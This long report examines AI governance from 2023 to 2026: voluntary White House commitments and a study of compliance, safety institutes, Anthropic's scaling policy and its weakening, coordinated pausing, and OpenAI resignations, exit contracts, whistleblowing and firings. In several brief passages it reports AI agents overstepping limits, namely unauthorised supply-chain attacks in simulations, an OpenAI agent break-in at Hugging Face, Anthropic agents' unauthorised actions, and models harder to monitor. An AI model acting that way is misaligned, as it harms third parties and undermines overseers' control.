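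ChatGPT could also explain the government response, as it could the effects attributed to the pause letter. Governments would probably have done something about AI in 2023 even if every researcher had kept quiet. The lab heads who signed the extinction statement also met ministers and presidents in person, and nobody can separate the influence of their signatures from that of their lobbying.

Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, yet in July the company made the same commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic. This rough comparison suggests that a White House invitation was enough to get companies to make commitments, at least ones that required little of them.

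The case that the researchers' warnings had an effect is strongest for Britain. The EU was already writing a law that covered many uses of AI, whereas the British government chose to focus a summit and an institute on the most capable models and their most extreme risks, which were the subject of the statement. The warnings plausibly influenced that choice. There is much less evidence that they influenced the American measures.

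### Whether companies kept the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 companies on these indicators, using only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

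| Signed | Company scores (%) | Group average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7, Inflection 36.7 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3, Nvidia 50.0, Salesforce 50.0, Cohere 43.4, Adobe 36.7, Palantir 36.7, Scale AI 36.7, Stability AI 36.7 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3 | – |

The reported average for all 16 is 53.3%. The September scores do not quite match their group's average. The figures would fit if Adobe had scored 50% instead of the listed 36.7%. The 36.7% is probably a misprint, because the paper also places Adobe between Salesforce and Cohere in a list that is otherwise in nearly descending order.

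Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average was 17% according to the paper's abstract and 22.9% according to its results section. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each scored at most 66.7%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%, but many earned the points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

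A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight was a promise to publish anything. A company that secured its model weights well but disclosed nothing about it would still score zero. High scores are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories did better because their existing business practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the companies had partly promised to continue what they were already doing. The researchers have no baseline from before July 2023 to test this, and they recommend that future signatories report what they changed.

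Signing the extinction statement did not predict a company's score either. The chief executives of Inflection and Stability AI had signed it, and their companies scored 30 points below Meta. Hinton had asked for safety to receive a share of resources comparable to that for development. None of the 30 indicators measures this, because the White House had not asked companies to commit to it.

### What lasted

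President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the requirement to report large training runs. The voluntary commitments formally remained in place, but the administration that had promised to remind companies of them had left office.

The US government returned to the subject in June 2026, for different reasons. Under Executive Order 14409, companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine certain new models before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials decide which models qualify based on how well the models can hack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks. In September the White House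 had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In one case, the administration went further than Biden's did, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

Both institutes still exist under new names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to fit Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, recounts how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" during a failure that had grounded every flight in the country.

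CAISI's position is weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent head, because one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and the next resigned a few months later. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular systems. It still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISI draft about evaluating how much help AI gives its users. Its access to models has also grown. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with it at the end of 2024, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed them too by June 2026 (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands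 Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The British institute has fared much better. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 but kept testing models for dangerous abilities. By its own count, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 frontier systems. It also publishes results that are awkward for the labs. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Three days later it described security changes to its own testing systems. It has also published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation.

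## Company promises to pause under stated conditions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause requested in the March letter would have ended. The letter's signatories had wanted every lab to stop immediately, whereas Anthropic promised to stop if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. This was the closest any frontier lab had come to what the signatories wanted.

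The letter probably did little to bring the policy about. Anthropic (2023) credited government proposals and a framework that the safety researcher Paul Christiano was developing with ARC Evals, a testing group later renamed METR. ARC Evals had begun testing GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before the model's release, which came before the letter. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalled working on the idea with METR in 2023 and listed a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". He had wanted to push companies to work on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

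### How a safety framework works

A company writing a safety framework names a capability it considers dangerous, chooses tests for it, and lists the safeguards a model with that capability would need. Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to someone planning a catastrophe.

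1. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had in mind events that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

2. Anthropic would test for this every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better techniques. It aimed to set the tests so that they triggered early, with a sixfold increase still to go before the real danger level. Suppose a model just missed the trigger at one test. By the next test its effective compute could have grown fourfold, which would leave a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, in hand.

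3. To go on training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. To release the model, it also needed world-class experts to try to extract dangerous help from it and fail.

4. If a test triggered and the security was ready, training would continue. Otherwise Anthropic would pause and check whether the test had been too sensitive. After a false alarm it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

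Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen the rules only after consulting governments.

A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found some lapses, which it still lists on its policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Most importantly, it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It judged the risk minimal, dropped the fixed buffer and extended the three-month interval to six months.

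### A better pause, or a limit companies set for themselves

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed the campaign for a pause but thought it lacked a coherent policy. He argued that a scaling policy was more concrete because it stated what would trigger a pause and, unlike the March letter, what would end it. A company that prepared its safeguards early enough would never have to pause, which made the promise much easier for a lab to accept.

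Karnofsky made the political argument in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree to stop once a test has shown danger. He hoped this wider agreement would lead to well-enforced regulation. Both arguments rely on government eventually taking over. Until it does, the company decides what counts as dangerous, writes the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy.

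Some critics objected to loose terms, such as the "significant expense" that a state would have to incur to steal a model. In the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and had only promised to do so before it trained ASL-3 models.

The IOU criticism has held up well. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each level before developing models at the level below. Two months later, Claude Opus 4 became Anthropic's first model to need ASL-3 protections, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts. Anthropic had added some thresholds for more advanced capabilities by then, but in 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely undefined.

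Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, later confirmed part of the worry about self-assessment. He wrote that under the old policy, staff writing a risk report would constantly have needed to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough, because any other conclusion would have had dire consequences for the company.

### The proposal for pausing together

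A lab that pauses alone loses its lead, and a conditional pledge by one lab does not solve this problem. Eleven days after Anthropic published its policy, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a solution. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a failed test at one lab would stop work at all of them.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. The lab whose model failed a safety evaluation would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. Other labs would receive notice and do the same. Investigators would then work out why the model had failed. The labs would resume only after reaching a safety threshold, possibly stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

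| Version | Why labs would pause | Who would monitor them | Who would let them resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each lab for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | The other labs | The labs together |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A law | A regulator | The regulator |

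They thought voluntary pausing would be the easiest to achieve but the least desirable. For the near term, they favoured the mutual auditor, which they considered close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what labs might accept. An auditor would also reduce labs' temptation to run tests in a way that kept their own models below the threshold.

Alaga and Schuett cited an expert survey in which 93% of 51 respondents agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett did not specify how dangerous is "sufficiently" dangerous, or how similar another lab's model must be before that lab has to stop. A real dispute would probably be about those two points. They also noted that a lab bound by contract could decide to pay the penalty and carry on, and that if there were several auditors, a lagging lab might try to trigger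 a pause to catch up.

Competition law was the obstacle they stressed most, because rivals that agree to stop developing a product may be breaking US or EU antitrust rules. They expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the problem, but did not claim to be experts. No such scheme is in force. Three years later, Anthropic was still asking for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" in a company post quoted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

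### How the promise spread and then weakened

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The companies would largely set those thresholds themselves.

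OpenAI loosened its version in April 2025. Its revised safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. This exception was much wider than Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause, because a competitor's product launch could be enough to invoke it.

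Anthropic kept its pledge in place for longer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still included a general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this on 24 February 2026 with promises that depend on competitors, and by July Anthropic had added a softer assurance.

| Version | Wording | When Anthropic must stop |
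|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Whenever its models outrun its safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Whenever it lacks those safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards, and its own fall short |
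| Anthropic, July 2026 | "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases | As in February |

The February promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic also made no promise to delay in the most likely situation, a close race where one rival has weak safeguards, because it would then have neither a clear lead nor competitors that are all careful.

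Anthropic replaced the old pledge with promises to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also kept a list of recommendations for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

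The company gave further reasons in *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials finished. The US government had meanwhile begun to prioritise competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

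Karnofsky was more candid about the timing, saying that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the next major thresholds within two years. He thought the company could not plausibly have the required security by then unless it paused, possibly for years, or put so much into security that the effect would be similar. He thought either would be a mistake. By this account, Anthropic gave up the promise when it expected it might soon have to keep it. But Karnofsky described the change mainly as a way to fix design flaws and wished it had come sooner.

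Many critics saw a broken promise. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, one recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Another said people had made career decisions based on the policy. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected such policies to change a great deal. He regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

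The critics are right that Anthropic committed to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to a British government initiative, called that commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. The policy included a procedure for amendments, but a reader in 2023 would have expected Anthropic to use it to adjust tests and safeguards, not to remove the commitment to pause.

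Anthropic has a better case on whether pausing alone would have done any good. Karnofsky argued that it would make the company "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals to recruit and raise money. One critic answered that a developer which speeds up to match a reckless competitor can no longer call itself the cautious one. Another thought that if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon useful protections, the company should say so loudly and campaign for a general pause. Neither reply shows that stopping alone would have reduced the danger. But competition was already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without a general exception for it.

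The change also made other companies' pledges less believable. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some observers now considered labs' safety commitments worthless. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, drew a different lesson, telling TIME that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

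A weaker form of the conditional pause may survive in Europe. Karnofsky wrote that regulation had not come close to requiring a pause under particular circumstances. But a commenter pointed to the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, under which companies agree to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, though each company makes the initial judgement itself.

### Whether a pledge ever stopped training

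There is no clear case of a company pausing because a pledge required it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, one developer pausing for safety while others continued development, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's pledge to pause came closest to taking effect in May 2025, when the company could no longer show convincingly that Claude Opus 4 posed little biological risk. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready, so Anthropic turned them on and did not pause. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) in this area. The work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common requirement. He is not a neutral source, but his account is specific and plausible. If he is right, the promise improved safety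 practice without slowing training.

OpenAI has come closest to a pause triggered by a framework. In August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and said that it required stronger safeguards. The framework therefore seems to have contributed to the decision. But OpenAI was also responding to the break-in by its own agents, and it is unclear whether the framework obliged it to stop training or only gave it a reason to. By 18 August the company was already rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

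Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after its own agents took unauthorised actions. It told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where its models train. By then it had withdrawn its general promise to pause.

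## The 2024 resignations at OpenAI and the right to speak out

On 14 May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which it had created to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after almost a decade. Jan Leike then posted "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported the next day.

Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 and then seemed to disappear from the company. He left without complaint, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work. Leike waited three days and then criticised the company at length. He wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken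 a backseat to shiny products." He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power for its research. He made no formal demand but urged the remaining employees to bring about "the cultural change that's needed", according to Goldman (2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a few weeks earlier, was much less famous. He had joined hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but gradually lost trust in its leadership. His refusal to sign an exit document changed the company more than either of the other departures did.

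### The missing computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest to check. When OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. This was a large promise, since computing power is an AI lab's main expense, but it was smaller than the "fifth of its computing power" that press reports usually mention, because it didn't include computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI's total later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

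OpenAI apparently never delivered even that amount. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people who said that the company had not provided it, and reported that the promise had no clear metric. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in April 2026 put the team's real share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of OpenAI's total, it could match the 2023 promise only if the total had grown ten- to twentyfold in less than a year, which is hard to believe. Without a metric, the shortfall can't be calculated exactly, but it looks too large for this to matter much.

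On the day Leike published his criticism, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. Safety researchers spread across a company may influence its products more than a separate team does. But OpenAI had promised computing power to this team, which no longer existed ten months later.

A writer in Lawfare went further than the evidence in concluding that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, and in 2026 it cited a dangerous capability as a reason to slow down a model. The evidence better supports Leike's narrower complaint that safety research kept losing out when teams competed for chips.

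His resignation does not seem to have changed this, and there is no sign that the remaining safety researchers got the missing computing power. On 28 May OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee, possibly in response to the departures. But the company announced the committee along with the news that it had begun training its next frontier model, which could also explain the timing.

### The exit contracts

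OpenAI paid employees partly in units, a form of equity tied to the company's profits. Employees vested, or earned, these units over time by staying at the company. Most companies can't take back equity once it has vested, but OpenAI had kept a way to do so. It told departing employees that to keep their vested units they had to sign a general release, which included a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested units.

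Piper (2024) revealed the arrangement on 17 May in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Former employees could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed without violating it. Current employees had little reason to know about it, since they would see it only when they left.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and he left expecting to lose his vested equity. It was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

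Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI documents. In two cases, the exit papers gave the former employee seven days to accept the terms or risk losing what could be millions of dollars. Altman had already apologised and said he "did not know this was happening", but Gizmodo pointed out that he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. The signatures do not prove that he lied, since a chief executive can sign papers without reading them closely, but they made it much harder to blame the policy on more junior staff.

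### How the contracts changed in six days

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI without signing the release |
| 14 May | Sutskever and Leike resign |
| 17 May | Leike explains his resignation; Vox reveals the exit terms |
| 18 May | Altman apologises and says that OpenAI is changing its exit documents |
| 22 May | Vox publishes leaked documents; executives answer employees' questions about the contracts |
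| 23 May | OpenAI confirms that it has removed the wording, promises not to cancel vested units and releases most former employees from the ban |

Kokotajlo was free to talk because he had refused to sign, but colleagues who had signed could not even explain their silence. The resignations of Sutskever and Leike then gave journalists a reason to ask why former OpenAI employees said so little in public, and Piper explained why in her article.

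Current OpenAI employees had also been raising concerns since the article was published, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). They could expect the same paperwork when they left, so their interest was personal as well as principled. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and several other executives faced questions from employees at a meeting on 22 May. The company confirmed the changes the next day.

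The main rival explanation comes from Altman, who said on 18 May that OpenAI was already revising its exit documents. If so, future leavers might have got a milder contract without any protest. But he did not say the company had planned to release people who had already signed, and it did that only after the leak and the staff meeting. The sequence took six days, the change matched the complaint exactly, and Altman apologised for the specific practice Vox had exposed. The protest very likely caused at least the release of former employees and the speed of the whole change. Credit belongs jointly to Kokotajlo, the people who leaked the documents, the journalists and the employees who complained.

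The concession was also easy to make. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, so it lost no money by giving up the threat to do so. It did not need competitors to act at the same time, and the change did not slow any training runs. Leike's complaint would have been much harder to satisfy, because OpenAI could not use the chips it gave his team for its products.

The release covered only "a majority" of former employees, apparently because OpenAI kept agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Anyone still bound might have been unable to say so, which made the exceptions hard to count. One former employee who had been released noticed that the old contract still forbade disclosing its existence, and asked OpenAI for permission before telling anyone. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

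### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also argued that whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

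Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called their companies reckless but gave few details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as a warning, since readers could not judge dangers that nobody described. It matters less for the signatories' request that companies commit to four principles, which concerned procedures.

| Principle | Result by late 2026 |
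|---|---|
| Make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risks, and do not retaliate by withholding vested pay | Mostly met at OpenAI and Anthropic; not at Meta; unclear at Google DeepMind |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met, through internal channels |
| Support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected | Mixed, and in dispute at OpenAI |
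| Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No known commitment from any of the four companies |

OpenAI's change to its contracts seems to have spread to Anthropic. In July 2024, after critics accused Anthropic of using hidden non-disparagement agreements, one of its co-founders wrote that the company had included such terms in its severance agreements by default, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, which was nine days after OpenAI backed down. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself.

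Meta, by contrast, was still willing to enforce non-disparagement clauses in 2025. That March, it used one to obtain an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who was not an AI researcher, from promoting her memoir. Little is public about Google DeepMind's exit terms.

No company seems to offer the full anonymous channel that the signatories described. OpenAI has a hotline, and Anthropic's 2025 policy let employees report breaches of that policy anonymously to the executive responsible for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies, including Meta and Google's parent, to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, but not about dangerous models. All of these channels lead to the company itself, while the signatories also wanted routes to regulators and independent experts. California added some legal protection in 2025, though late amendments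 narrowed who qualifies for it, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. The institute linked the publication to press reports on OpenAI's contracts. Outsiders can now read what the company has promised, but they still cannot see how it handles complaints.

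The fourth principle was the hardest to accept because it would let employees decide when the other routes had failed and then publish company secrets. A company could reasonably fear that someone with a weak case would use it. But without some version of it, an employee whose warning the board ignores has nowhere else to take the details.

### The federal whistleblower bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The Right to Warn signatories had described this gap in whistleblower protection 11 months earlier, so their letter may well have influenced the bill. Federal employees have had protection under the same standard for decades, so Grassley also had an older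 model to copy.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government body, because protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. Under the bill, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. The bill's standard is also broader than California's, which applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

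The bill would protect reports made inside or outside the company and stop employers from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment also covers contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

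In late August 2026 all of these were still proposals. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave Grassley's text its best chance of a vote. By mid-September, dozens of other AI bills were before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). More than two years after the letter, its signatories had influenced the content of proposed laws, but those proposals did not yet protect anyone who wanted to speak out.

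Even under a good law, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders have just as much trouble ruling retaliation out.

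### Later departures and the closing of safety teams

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. He could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready to handle it. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

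Miles Brundage supported part of this account when he left in October. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI and led a team that advised the company and the wider world on preparing for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that he wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also thought he would be more convincing from outside, because people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype. When he left, OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other groups.

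Brundage objected to limits on what he could publish while still employed. The May concession did not address those limits because it covered only what people could say after leaving, although it probably made it easier for him to mention them.

Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. Fortune (2025) put the remark in its headline. One company cannot end an industry-wide race, so his statement gave OpenAI even less to act on than Leike's had.

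The company also kept reorganising the people who worked on risk. In July 2024 it replaced the head of its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, without a public announcement, and his successor later left the role. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had worked to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI had by then closed three groups with a safety or mission brief in under two years. Critics inside the company had fewer colleagues assigned to work on the same concerns, though the reorganisations do not show that the work stopped.

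That same month, at least four prominent employees left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, and several of them made public statements. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter with footnotes, and another departing employee wrote an opinion piece for the *New York Times*. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) called this "loud quitting". Before May 2024, an OpenAI employee who left with such a public farewell could have lost all their vested equity. The departures suggest that people felt freer to speak once they had left. The companies kept releasing products just as rapidly.

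### The firings of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a testing group, and Redwood Research to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The three said that Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" that the July 2026 staff statement used.

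OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before the 2026 dispute, which was about much the same kind of conduct. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever's, and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing sensitive details, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

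On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs whose behaviour is harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each gave a separate account of the dismissal.

- Korbak said that he learned the reason only verbally, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong, or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
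- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He had been working on ways to keep models monitorable, with support from board members and executives. The letter added that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She had opened a sensitive message by mistake, she wrote, and told the executive "within minutes".

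They argued that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. Wang said, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three had posted on X in September in support of pacing or about safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

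OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a significant breach of trust. It told reporters that there was a "pattern of misconduct" and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three for their contributions to safety and denied any retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also endorsed the requests in their letter that OpenAI bring in independent safety auditors, keep models monitorable and let its researchers talk openly with outsiders.

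OpenAI did not say which policies the three had broken, or how it protects employees who raise concerns. It had legitimate reasons for discretion, because the details might expose confidential research or private information about the people involved. Its account is also consistent with what the researchers admit, which is that Wang opened a sensitive email and Balesni shared material outside the company. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers had permission and whether the conduct deserved dismissal. No outside reviewer is known to have examined the evidence.

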